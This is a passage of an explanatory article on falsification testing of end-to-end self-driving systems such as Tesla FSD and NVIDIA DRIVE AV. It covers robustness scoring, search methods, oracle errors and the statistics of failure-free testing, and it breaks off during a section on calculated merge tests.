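# Falsification Testing of End-to-End Driving Systems such as Tesla FSD and NVIDIA DRIVE

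## End-to-end driving systems and the search for their failures

An end-to-end driving system uses trained neural networks to turn sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands, with few or no hand-written rules in between. Falsification testing searches, usually in a simulator, for a situation in which such a system breaks a stated requirement, such as never touching a pedestrian. Finding one shows that the system does not always meet the requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove that it always will.

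The two commercial systems that matter most here are Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla sells to owners of its cars, and DRIVE AV, which NVIDIA supplies to carmakers, starting with Mercedes-Benz. Both companies keep their in-car software closed, so outside researchers mostly search for failures in other driving models. Any result therefore needs to name the system under test, meaning the exact software version tested and, if it matters, the hardware.

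### From separate modules to one network

For more than two decades, most self-driving cars used a modular pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its stages. Perception software finds and classifies the objects in the sensor data. Prediction software forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. A planner picks a safe and comfortable path, and a controller converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage passes data to the next in a form an engineer can read, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds.

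Those hand-overs are convenient places to test. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A tester can compare the perception list with the pedestrian's true position, or skip the cameras and feed the planner an invented list. If the car hits the pedestrian, the tester can tell from the log whether perception missed her or the planner left too little room.

An end-to-end system takes in raw images and outputs a path. Developers train the whole model together, using errors in the final path to adjust every layer. NVIDIA's safety report on autonomous vehicles calls this design "AV 2.0" and the older one "AV 1.0". The values inside the network have no agreed meaning, and there may be no list of detected pedestrians to check. The tester therefore has to supply complete, realistic sensor data and judge the driving itself.

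Some end-to-end designs still keep recognisable perception and prediction parts inside the jointly trained network. Alpamayo, a family of driving models that NVIDIA (2026) publishes for developers, outputs a written explanation of each manoeuvre along with the path. The explanation is useful to a tester only if it matches what the car does. NVIDIA reports that extra training on the first Alpamayo model raised the consistency between the two by 37%, so there was considerable mismatch before that training. Tesla, by contrast, has replaced a display that drew the cars, lanes and objects FSD had detected. Version 15, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), shows a realistic video that the driving network generates. A car missing from the old display pointed to a perception error, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell what a car missing from the generated video would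 mean for the planned path.

Developers accepted this because hand-written rules never covered the variety of real traffic. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual training as two steps. The network first learns to copy human drivers from fleet recordings, which makes it good at ordinary driving but weak in situations the recordings rarely include. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for improvements such as larger safety margins and fewer interventions, partly in simulated versions of rare events. A tester therefore knows to look for failures in situations that training covered thinly, but not which of those situations will cause a crash.

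### Automation levels and operating conditions

The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026) describes the levels between. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions but must retake the wheel on request, within ten seconds for Mercedes' Drive Pilot. At Level 4 the car drives without human supervision in a fixed operating area, as robotaxis do. NVIDIA's safety report departs from common usage by placing robotaxis at Level 5. Marketers have added "Level 2++" for supervised systems that handle city streets, but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that no standard defines the term.

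The meaning of a failure depends on the car's level of automation. If a Level 2 car drifts towards a kerb and its driver corrects it, the software has failed even though the car has not crashed. Crash counts from the road therefore measure the software and the driver together, whereas a simulator with no driver model measures only the software.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. In 2023, The Verge's *We put our faith in Mercedes-Benz’s first-of-its-kind autonomous Drive Pilot feature* described a very narrow domain for Drive Pilot: mapped freeways, traffic-jam speeds up to 40 mph, a vehicle ahead, readable markings, no rain and no darkness. A tester could come close to listing the situations it would meet. FSD operates on city streets as well as highways, and its limits are less precisely defined. When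 Finland approved the system in November 2026, a specialist at the transport agency said only that its operation "may be subject to various limitations" if snow or slush covers the cameras, as Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland* reported. A wider domain gives testers more situations to search, and vague limits leave more room for argument over whether a simulated crash counts as a failure.

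### The two systems in late 2026

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a camera-based Level 2 system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 replaced Tesla's rule-based C++ driving code in 2024 with a single neural network running from camera input to vehicle controls. The code is closed, so outsiders cannot check how complete the replacement was. Version 15 began reaching a first wave of US customers on 21 November 2026. Fleet trackers had at first logged it only on Model Ys with Tesla's AI4 computer, and cars with the older HW3 computer run a cut-down "v14.3 Lite". Several different systems are therefore being tested under the name FSD at the same time.

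Tesla listed 18 markets for the supervised system on 20 November, 11 of them in Europe, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe et en France* (2026). Italy provisionally approved it the same day, as Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026) reported. The system is called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because the German transport ministry considered the old name misleading for a system that does not take over the driving task.

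Software related to FSD drives Tesla's robotaxis. In October 2026 the service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, mainly on low-speed routes, and California still required a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla's release notes for version 15 mention a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into an internal description, which FSD shares with the robotaxis. The two systems are still not the same, so a robotaxi result is at best indirect evidence about a customer's car.

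NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV as an end-to-end model that does the core driving, with a classical safety stack running in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. The safety stack draws on the company's Halos safety system. It might brake in time to prevent a crash that the end-to-end model would have caused, but it might also brake when it should not. A falsification search that runs only the end-to-end model can therefore report failures that the full system would avoid and miss failures that occur only when the two run together.

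DRIVE AV will reach drivers as MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 feature that follows a navigation route through city streets. In January 2026 NVIDIA expected it on US roads in the Mercedes CLA by the end of the year, but Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page, updated in November, now gives the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Selected customers in California can try it from December, with their hands on the wheel, according to DeMattia (2026) in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Mercedes' own dates are a better guide than La Rocco's October account, which treats the North American launch as having already happened. The feature is already on sale in China under the same name, but Mercedes developed that version with a different supplier, Momenta, so a fault in a Chinese CLA would not be a finding about DRIVE AV.

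End-to-end models are also already on the road in Mercedes' simpler MB.Drive Assist and comma.ai's openpilot. The Business Times' *What I learned ‘driving’ a Mercedes with next-level AI* (2026) describes MB.Drive Assist as a mix of algorithms and end-to-end models.

### Finding a failure, ruling failures out, counting them

Testing a driving system can serve three aims, and reports on self-driving safety often don't distinguish between them. Falsification looks for at least one failure. Verification tries to prove that none exists. Statistical estimation measures how often failures occur.

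An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Another car cuts in ahead, and the two cars must never touch. The scenario's two parameters are the gap the other car leaves, from 5 to 50 metres, and the closing speed between the cars, from 0 to 15 metres per second. Suppose the system under test fails whenever the gap is below 8 metres and the closing speed is above 12 metres per second.

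- A falsification search succeeds as soon as it tries, say, 7 metres and 13 metres per second. If it then keeps sampling nearby, half of its runs may end in a crash, and that half says nothing about the road.
- Verification has to cover every combination of gap and speed, and here it would fail, correctly.
- Estimation needs to know how people actually cut in. The failing corner takes up 1.3% of the range (3/45 of the gaps times 3/15 of the speeds). If real drivers enter it once in 100,000 cut-ins, the failure rate is 0.001% per cut-in.

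Let X be the set of scenarios in the operational design domain and p(x) the probability that scenario x occurs on the road. Falsification means searching for one x in X that breaks the requirement. Verification means trying to prove that X contains no such x. Estimation means approximating the sum of p(x) over every x that breaks the requirement, or the integral if the scenario parameters vary continuously.

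Of verification, estimation and falsification, verification is the hardest for an end-to-end system because its input is images. A proof would need a formal description of every image that could show a car cutting in, including at dusk, in spray, or through a dirty lens, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. Estimation is difficult because serious failures are rare and p(x) is uncertain. Tesla's published miles per collision are an attempt at estimation, but with a driver supervising the system. Falsification requires less than either, so researchers can do it with a single model and a modest simulator, but it cannot certify that a system is safe.

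### Why a good replay score can hide bad driving

In an open-loop test, the tester replays recorded sensor data and compares the system's output with what the human driver did. The output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering and braking move the car, and the next image shows the scene from the car's new position.

On a straight road, a model with a very slight pull to the left might steer along a curve with a radius of 10 kilometres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The sideways drift after a distance s is roughly s²/2R, where R is the radius, so after one second the car is 2 centimetres off. In the open-loop test, the next recorded frame shows the car back in the middle of the lane because the human driver kept it there, so the model is never more than a few centimetres out and scores very well. In the closed loop, the drift accumulates, reaching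 half a metre after five seconds and two metres after ten. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line after a little over six seconds.

A competent model would notice the drift and steer back, but to do so it must handle images from an off-centre position. A recording of careful human driving contains few such images, so replaying it never tests the skill that decides the outcome. Replay can also unfairly mark down a model for braking earlier than the human did, even when this does no harm.

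NVIDIA's figures for Alpamayo include open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same models, and they suggest no fixed conversion rate between the two. In the open-loop test, a model proposes six paths for the next 6.4 seconds, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. This is generous, because a car can drive only one path. The error was 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1 Nano, 0.916 for its successor, 1.5 Nano, and 0.911 for the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super. In closed-loop simulation, where a higher score is better, the three scored 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50. From the first model to the second, the open-loop error fell by a quarter while the closed-loop score nearly doubled. From the second to the third, the open-loop error fell by half a centimetre, and the closed-loop gain fell within NVIDIA's stated margins (0.10 and 0.13).

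### Who can run which system

Falsification in the full sense needs closed-loop runs, often thousands of them, on software the tester can start, stop and restart at will. Outsiders cannot do this with the FSD or DRIVE AV software in customers' cars. They can drive an FSD car on a road or a track and film what happens, but doing the same with DRIVE AV has so far mostly required an invitation. On La Rocco's test drive through central Berlin, the Mercedes handled lorries, cargo bikes and a construction site without needing him to step in, but it took one right turn so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. La Rocco saw that turn only once, whereas a tester with the software in a simulator would rerun it with the cyclist a metre closer, or a little faster, until the car violated the requirement or the search used up its allotted runs.

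Research models are easier to access. NVIDIA releases Alpamayo's trained weights and the source code of a closed-loop simulator, AlpaSim, so anyone with a large enough graphics processor can search the models for failures. NVIDIA says the published Alpamayo models are not its self-driving stack. They run in data centres, where developers use them as teachers to train smaller models for the car. The research models and the product may be getting closer. Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* lists an "Alpamayo Stack" among the components of the German version, and NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such smaller models around the turn of 2027. Even then, compressing a network can remove some faults and introduce others, and the test would still leave out the classical safety stack. A crash that Alpamayo causes in AlpaSim is a good reason to try the same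 scenario on DRIVE AV, which at present only NVIDIA and its partners can do.

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people use under supervision on public roads, is unusual because comma.ai publishes its software. Researchers can therefore examine and run the same software as customers. That makes openpilot the closest thing to a shipped end-to-end product that outsiders can test properly. But its network, cameras and training data differ from those of other systems, so a failure in openpilot does not show that other systems fail the same way.

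## How falsification works and what an unsuccessful search shows

A tester who can run a driving model in a simulator still has to choose the situations to run it in. Falsification automates that choice. A program scores each run by how close the car came to breaking the requirement, then uses the scores to pick the next situation. The loop goes like this:

1. The tester picks a type of situation, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead of the car, and lists the parameters that can vary, with a range for each. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this a logical scenario. Giving every parameter a value turns it into a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.
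2. The simulator runs the concrete scenario with the system under test driving. It records where everything was, and how fast it was moving, at each time step.
3. A checking program compares the recording with the requirement and computes a robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it.
4. An optimiser takes the robustness values so far and proposes new parameter values, usually ones that it predicts will score lower.
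5. The simulator runs the new scenario, and the loop continues until a run breaks the requirement or the tester's budget runs out.

The falsification loop doesn't depend on how the driving system works inside. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this black-box testing and describes it as often the only feasible option for large systems. Methods that prove properties from a network's weights work on small networks, but generally not on ones with millions or billions of parameters.

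### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in a 2004 paper, and Fainekos and Pappas introduced the idea of scoring how well a run satisfies a formula in 2006.

The smallest STL statement compares a quantity with a threshold. If d is the distance to a pedestrian in metres, d(t) − 1 ≥ 0 means that at time t the car is at least one metre away. Words such as "not", "and", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these comparisons into longer requirements. Each has a rule for computing the robustness value, written ρ. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives the standard ones:

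- For a single comparison f(x(t)) ≥ 0, ρ is simply f(x(t)).
- For "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", ρ is min(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂)).
- For "always φ" during a time interval, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over every time t′ in the interval.
- For "eventually φ" during a time interval, ρ is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over every time t′ in the interval.

"Always" takes the minimum because a violation at any moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because the condition needs to hold only once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines "always φ" as "not eventually not φ", which gives −max(−ρ) = min ρ.

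Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian, and its distance from her, second by second, is 20, 11, 5, 2.5 and 2.5 metres. The requirement "always at least 1 metre away" then has a robustness value of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. A car that never moved would score higher, which is one reason the Toyota slides call a simple requirement like "Never crash" "not sufficient". The tester could add "and within 30 seconds the car is at least 5 metres past the crossing". If the car stays where it stopped, 2.5 metres short, that part scores −2.5 − 5 = −7.5. The whole requirement scores min(1.5, −7.5) = −7.5, so the run fails even though the car hit nobody.

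Taking the minimum also discards information, since a run with one near miss can score the same as a run with five. When a requirement mixes units, the part with the larger numbers tends to dominate. If one part is in metres and another is in degrees of steering, the search may focus only on the steering. In their survey, Corso and colleagues suggest rescaling the quantities first, but that requires their ranges, which the tester may not know in advance.

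### A pedestrian steps out

In a simple invented case, a pedestrian steps into the car's path 20 metres ahead. The car keeps its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If its speed is v, it covers 0.5v metres before it starts to brake and v²/12 metres while braking. The margin left when it stops is

m(v) = 20 − (0.5v + v²/12).

At 10 m/s the margin is about +6.7 metres. At 14 m/s, roughly 50 km/h, it is −3.3 metres, so the car needs 3.3 metres more road than it has. The margin reaches zero near 12.8 m/s.

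With a real driving model in the simulator, the tester would not have this formula, only the margin from each run. If the first two runs are at 10 and 14 m/s, a straight line between their margins crosses zero at 12.67 m/s. A run at that speed leaves 0.3 metres. A new line between this run and the one at 14 m/s crosses zero at 12.78 m/s, where the margin is about a centimetre, so the tester has found the boundary in four runs. With only "pass" or "fail" results, the tester could keep halving the interval, trying 12, 13, 12.5 and 12.75 m/s, but after six runs in all would know only that the boundary lies between 12.75 and 13 m/s.

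The robustness value distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, but a poorly chosen value may not separate a light collision from a severe one. From 14 m/s, the car slows only to about 6.3 m/s before it hits the pedestrian. The recorded distance between them stops at zero, so a severe crash would score the same as a light touch. To tell them apart, the tester can score the speed at impact or let the simulated car pass through the pedestrian and measure where it stops.

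A more realistic test also varies the pedestrian's walking speed and the trigger distance, which is how far away the car is when she sets off. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) varies these two parameters and the car's speed in a pedestrian test. In this example, she starts 3 metres to the side of the car's 2-metre-wide path when the car is 40 metres away. The car is 4.5 metres long, travels at 12 m/s and does not respond to her until she enters its path. At this speed, it would have passed the test in the first version of the example with 2 metres to spare.

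At a walking speed of 1.2 m/s, she enters the path when the car is 10 metres away, and it hits her. At 1.5 m/s, she has just cleared the path when the front of the car is about 2 metres from her. At 0.7 m/s, the whole car passes before she reaches the path. The car hits her at walking speeds from about 0.8 to 1.4 m/s and misses her at speeds above or below that range, which shifts whenever the car's speed or the trigger distance changes. A search that tested only the slowest and fastest walking speeds would produce two passes and might end without finding a crash.

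### How the optimiser chooses the next scenario

Random sampling needs only a range for each parameter, or a distribution if the tester has one. No run depends on another, so a thousand computers can share the work. But random sampling is slow to find rare failures. In the cut-in example earlier, the failing corner took up 1.3% of the range. Uniform sampling would need 75 runs on average to land in it, and about 225 runs for a 95% chance of doing so. If a failure required ten parameters each to fall in a particular tenth of its range, uniform sampling would need ten billion runs on average. Sorokin and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per run for their pedestrian test in the detailed simulator CARLA. At that speed, ten billion runs would take one computer over 9,000 years.

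An evolutionary search starts with a small random set of scenarios and keeps those with the lowest robustness values. It creates new scenarios by mixing the parameters of two it kept and by slightly changing single values. In the pedestrian example, the search would keep the run at 1.5 m/s because it was a near miss. Slowing the pedestrian slightly, to 1.3 m/s, would then produce a crash. The method needs a robustness value that falls as danger rises, and enough runs for several generations. It handles many parameters well, but Corso and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to converge on the worst case. Mixing two dangerous scenarios can also produce a harmless one, such as when it combines a fast pedestrian from one with a long trigger distance from the other.

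Evolutionary searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly, because scenarios derived from one that ended in a crash usually end in a crash too. Duplicates can also inflate the results of other automatic generators. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that generates traffic scenarios, in which 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents but only four of those accidents were distinct. The others differed in objects irrelevant to what the car should do. A count of failures is therefore a poor measure of how much a search has found.

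Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, make more use of near misses. Their tool, Foresee, finds the moments in a safe run when another road user came close to the car's path. It reruns only the seconds around each moment, with small changes such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle, so it doesn't have to simulate the uneventful minutes before. This matters because finding failures can take a lot of simulation. They report that an earlier tool, DriveFuzz, took about 19 minutes per violation, and another, AV-Fuzzer, took about 20 simulations per failure.

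Bayesian optimisation suits a tester who can do only a few dozen or a few hundred runs. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness value of any untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then picks a scenario where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high. It tolerates noise, so two runs of the same scenario may give different values. But a Gaussian process becomes slow and inaccurate as the number of parameters and runs grows. It also usually assumes that similar scenarios give similar values, yet the value may jump at the edge of the crash band, where a slightly slower walker passes behind the car instead of walking into it. A smooth model can miss a narrow band entirely.

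All three methods fix a scenario's parameters before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing instead changes the environment at every time step, in response to what has happened so far. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the method as a way to find the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn more reward. The program controls the surroundings of the system under test and earns the most reward when that system fails in a plausible way.

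*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pedestrian crossing. The system tested was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, which is a formula for following traffic, not an end-to-end system. The model drove at 25 mph and ignored pedestrians who were not yet in the road. At each step, the learner set six numbers per pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Over 100 steps, that is 600 numbers per pedestrian, far too many to search as a single list.

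The reward had three parts:

- A collision earned 0.
- A run that ended without a collision earned −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- Every earlier step cost log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen action was from typical behaviour.

The large penalty pushes the learner towards collisions, and the distance term scores failed attempts by how close they came to one. The small penalties favour collisions that need the least unusual behaviour. Koren and colleagues compared two learning methods, a tree search and a neural network. Both produced collisions by exploiting the car's failure to account for people beside the road. The neural network found more likely collisions with fewer simulator steps.

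Which failure counts as "most likely" depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average keeps her speed and direction, with small random changes, and left a more realistic model to later work. If real pedestrians hesitate or run when they see a car, the ranking of failures could change completely.

The neural network version also needed the simulator's internal state and a new training run for each starting position, until Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) redesigned it in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that adaptive stress testing, like other falsification methods, tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. Lee offers a variant that searches for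 scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to look for faults that a software update introduced.

### Testing a network that takes in images

One full-HD colour image holds about 6.2 million numbers, so ten seconds of driving at ten images a second gives an end-to-end system about 620 million numbers from a single camera. A search over the pixels would mostly produce pictures that no camera could take. Testers therefore search over scenario parameters and use the simulator to render the images. This keeps the search small, but it can only find failures that depend on something the tester chose to vary. If the model mistakes a pedestrian in a grey coat for part of a wall, a search over speeds and distances with one pedestrian in a red coat will never find that failure.

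Some established methods also need signals that an end-to-end system lacks. Koren and colleagues, for example, added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position. With an end-to-end system, the tester has to add the error to the image, as glare, blur or dirt on the lens. The robustness value can reflect only how the car drives, which may look normal until the last second. A model that detects the pedestrian late can score the same as one that detects her early until she steps out.

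The same scenario may also give different results each time it is run. A driving network may choose at random among several plausible paths, and small timing differences in the simulator may change the images it receives. If a model hits the pedestrian in 20% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time, and five runs will all miss it about a third of the time. Koren and colleagues' version of adaptive stress testing assumes that repeating the same actions reproduces the same run, which is true only if the tester also controls the randomness inside the driving system. The tester can fix the random seed, but then has to rerun the failure with other seeds to learn how often it happens.

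Restarting a run halfway, as Foresee does, has a similar problem. A network that uses earlier images as well as the current one starts the shortened run without that history, so it may drive differently than it did in the full run.

The boundary search in the pedestrian example also relies on the assumption that a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Li and colleagues checked this on four end-to-end research models (InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive) and four modular systems by varying how much room other vehicles left at merges, lane changes and intersections. All four end-to-end models sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected types of scenario. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did this, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. A pass at 12.7 m/s therefore does not establish that an end-to-end model will pass at 11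 m/s, so the tester also has to sample the supposedly safe side of the boundary.

### Telling a fault from an unavoidable crash

The test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed, can be wrong in both directions. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when the oracle fails the car for a crash it could not have avoided. Testers can easily produce such crashes by accident, because an optimiser rewarded for collisions is rewarded whether or not the car could have avoided them. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by AV-Fuzzer that attributed 151 (79%) to the other vehicles. For a different method, whose simulated traffic drove at constant speed whatever happened, all 1,109 accidents were attributed to the other vehicles. The problem comes from how the tools generate traffic, so anyone who tests an end-to-end system with similar tools will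 face it too.

Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it often made pedestrians walk into the side of a passing car. In the pedestrian example, this happens at walking speeds of about 0.8 to 0.9 m/s.

They addressed this by counting a collision only if the car had broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which define a minimum safe distance and how a driver must respond once the distance becomes too short. They ran the original and revised versions on a simple car-following model and drew 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. With the revised reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run.

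For a stationary obstacle and a car that does not accelerate, the minimum safe distance under these rules is vr + v²/(2b), where r is the response time and b the braking rate. With r = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s², this equals the stopping distance in the pedestrian example. At 14 m/s it is 23.3 metres, so a pedestrian who steps out at 20 metres is closer than the minimum. If the car then brakes as required, it would not be at fault under the rules that Corso, Du and colleagues used.

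Whether the crash counts as a failure depends on which driver the requirement uses as its standard. A feasible automated system that reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would stop in about 15 metres and never reach her. A human who took one second to react and braked at 7 m/s² would need 28 metres and would hit her. The car in the example does better than this human but worse than the feasible system, so it fails only by the system's standard. A stricter requirement could also cover whether the car should have been travelling at 14 m/s beside parked vans. The tester has to settle these questions before the search begins, because the optimiser will exploit any gap in the oracle's definition of failure.

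A false acceptance is the opposite error, in which the system passes a test that required no response. The run with the slow walker at 0.7 m/s is an example, since a car with its cameras switched off would also have passed it. Li and colleagues propose counting a test only if the car would fail it by keeping its speed. This rule would also change how one interprets large totals of uneventful simulated driving, since many of those runs may contain no conflict.

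### What a search without failures proves

If the tester samples at random and finds no failures, the number of runs sets an upper bound on the system's failure rate. If the tester draws n scenarios independently, with the same frequencies as on the road, and the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

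After 3,000 clean runs, for example, the bound is 0.1%. With Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula in the survey by Corso and colleagues, the same bound at the same confidence would take about 1.8 million clean runs. The inequality is much weaker because it has to hold for any true failure rate, including rates near one half, where random variation is greatest.

This argument about road driving comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the US research organisation RAND. Americans were then dying on the road at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Showing that it was better takes many more miles, because the test has to separate two similar rates. Li and colleagues cite a figure of over 11 billion miles to demonstrate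 safety at 95% significance and 80% power, which means that a car that really is safer has an 80% chance of passing. This was RAND's figure for a car 20% safer than human drivers.

The same arithmetic works for hours. For a target of at most one serious failure in 10⁷ hours, the fleet needs 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day cover 365,000 hours a year, so they would need about 82 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, or 130 years. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but developers update it several times a year. Ten thousand simulators running in real time could cover 3 × 10⁷ hours in 125 days, but the bound would then apply to simulated traffic and sensors.

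The rule of three does not apply to a guided search. It requires independent runs, but in a guided search each scenario depends on earlier results. It also requires scenarios in their real proportions, which a guided search deliberately departs from. For example, an optimiser might spend 3,000 runs near the braking boundary in clear weather and find no crash. With n = 3,000, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model fails whenever the sun is low, a condition absent from those runs but present in 1% of real crossings, the true rate is ten times that bound.

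A search that finds no failures can still be useful evidence if the tester knows how good the search is at finding them. The tester can check this by planting a fault. In the example, lengthening the car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds lowers the boundary from 12.8 to 11.4 m/s, so a search over speeds up to 12 m/s should now find crashes. If it doesn't, its failure to find crashes with the unmodified car is weak evidence of safety. If it finds the planted fault every time, the tester has some reason to think that the original car has no similar fault in that range, but still can't infer a failure rate.

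Another approach is to measure how evenly the runs fill the parameter ranges. Corso and colleagues describe dispersion, the radius of the largest region that contains no run. A grid with ten values per parameter leaves only small gaps, but it takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and ten billion for ten. Even a small gap can contain a narrow failure unless the system behaves consistently between neighbouring points, which the end-to-end models in Li and colleagues' tests did not always do.

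### Recovering a failure rate

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate how often the system would fail on the road. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) that makes failures common, then corrects each failure by how over-represented it was. With p(x) again the probability of scenario x on the road, and N the number of runs, the estimated failure rate is

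(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

In the earlier cut-in example, real drivers entered the failing corner once in 100,000 cut-ins. Suppose the tester changes the sampling so that half of all runs fall in the corner, leaving the relative frequencies within the corner and outside it unchanged. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 3%, and plain random sampling would need around 100 million runs to match it.

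The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the tester has not noticed a second failing region, which real drivers enter five times in 100,000. The true rate is then 0.00006. The new sampling scheme samples this region even less often than plain sampling does, and 1,000 runs have a 97.5% chance of missing it. Most of the time, the estimate will be six times too low, with a small error bar. If one run does land there, its weight is 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, more than thirty times too high. Corso and colleagues treat large weights like this as a sign that q is a bad choice, but no such weight appears in the more common case, where every run misses the region.

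A guided search can help by locating failures first, so that the tester can build q around them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that finds individual failures, and the most likely one, while estimating the failure rate. But the tester cannot simply put the runs of an ordinary guided search into the formula, because the tester has to know the probability with which the search chose each scenario.

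A good q is hard to find when runs are long. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) instead uses the robustness value to break a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For example, one run in 50 might bring the car within 5 metres of a pedestrian, one in 40 of those might come within 2 metres, and one in 50 of those might end in a collision. The probability of a collision is the product of the three, one in 100,000, and a few hundred runs are enough for a rough estimate of each step. The method copies the partial runs that have come closest to failure and continues each copy differently, so the simulator must be able to resume from the middle of a run and restore the driving network's internal state.

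Both methods also need p(x). For a cut-in, recordings of real traffic can supply the distribution of gaps and speeds, but testing an end-to-end system also requires realistic frequencies for everything else that changes the image. If the assumed frequency of the failing scenarios is ten times too low, the estimated failure rate will also be ten times too low, however many runs the tester makes.

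## Search experiments on driving models that researchers can run

Researchers have found many failures in end-to-end driving models, but few of the most detailed results come from falsification in the strict sense, where a guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Other testers write scenarios by hand, generate them from text, replay recordings, or calculate them in advance. A crash in any of these scenarios is still a valid counterexample.

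### Calculated tests at merges and junctions

Critical configuration testing, or CCTest, calculates the hardest situations that a car should still be able to handle. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) used it in the CARLA simulator to test the research models InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive. The models sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one.

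In the merge test, the car under test joins a main road at a yield sign. Another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and a third car is stopped further along. The car under test can wait or pull out. Pulling out is safe only if the approaching car has room to brake and the car under test can stop before it reaches the stopped car. Let v be the speed limit, B(v) the distance a car needs to brake from that speed, and T the time the car under test takes to clear the merge zone. The approaching car must then be at least vT + B(v) away.

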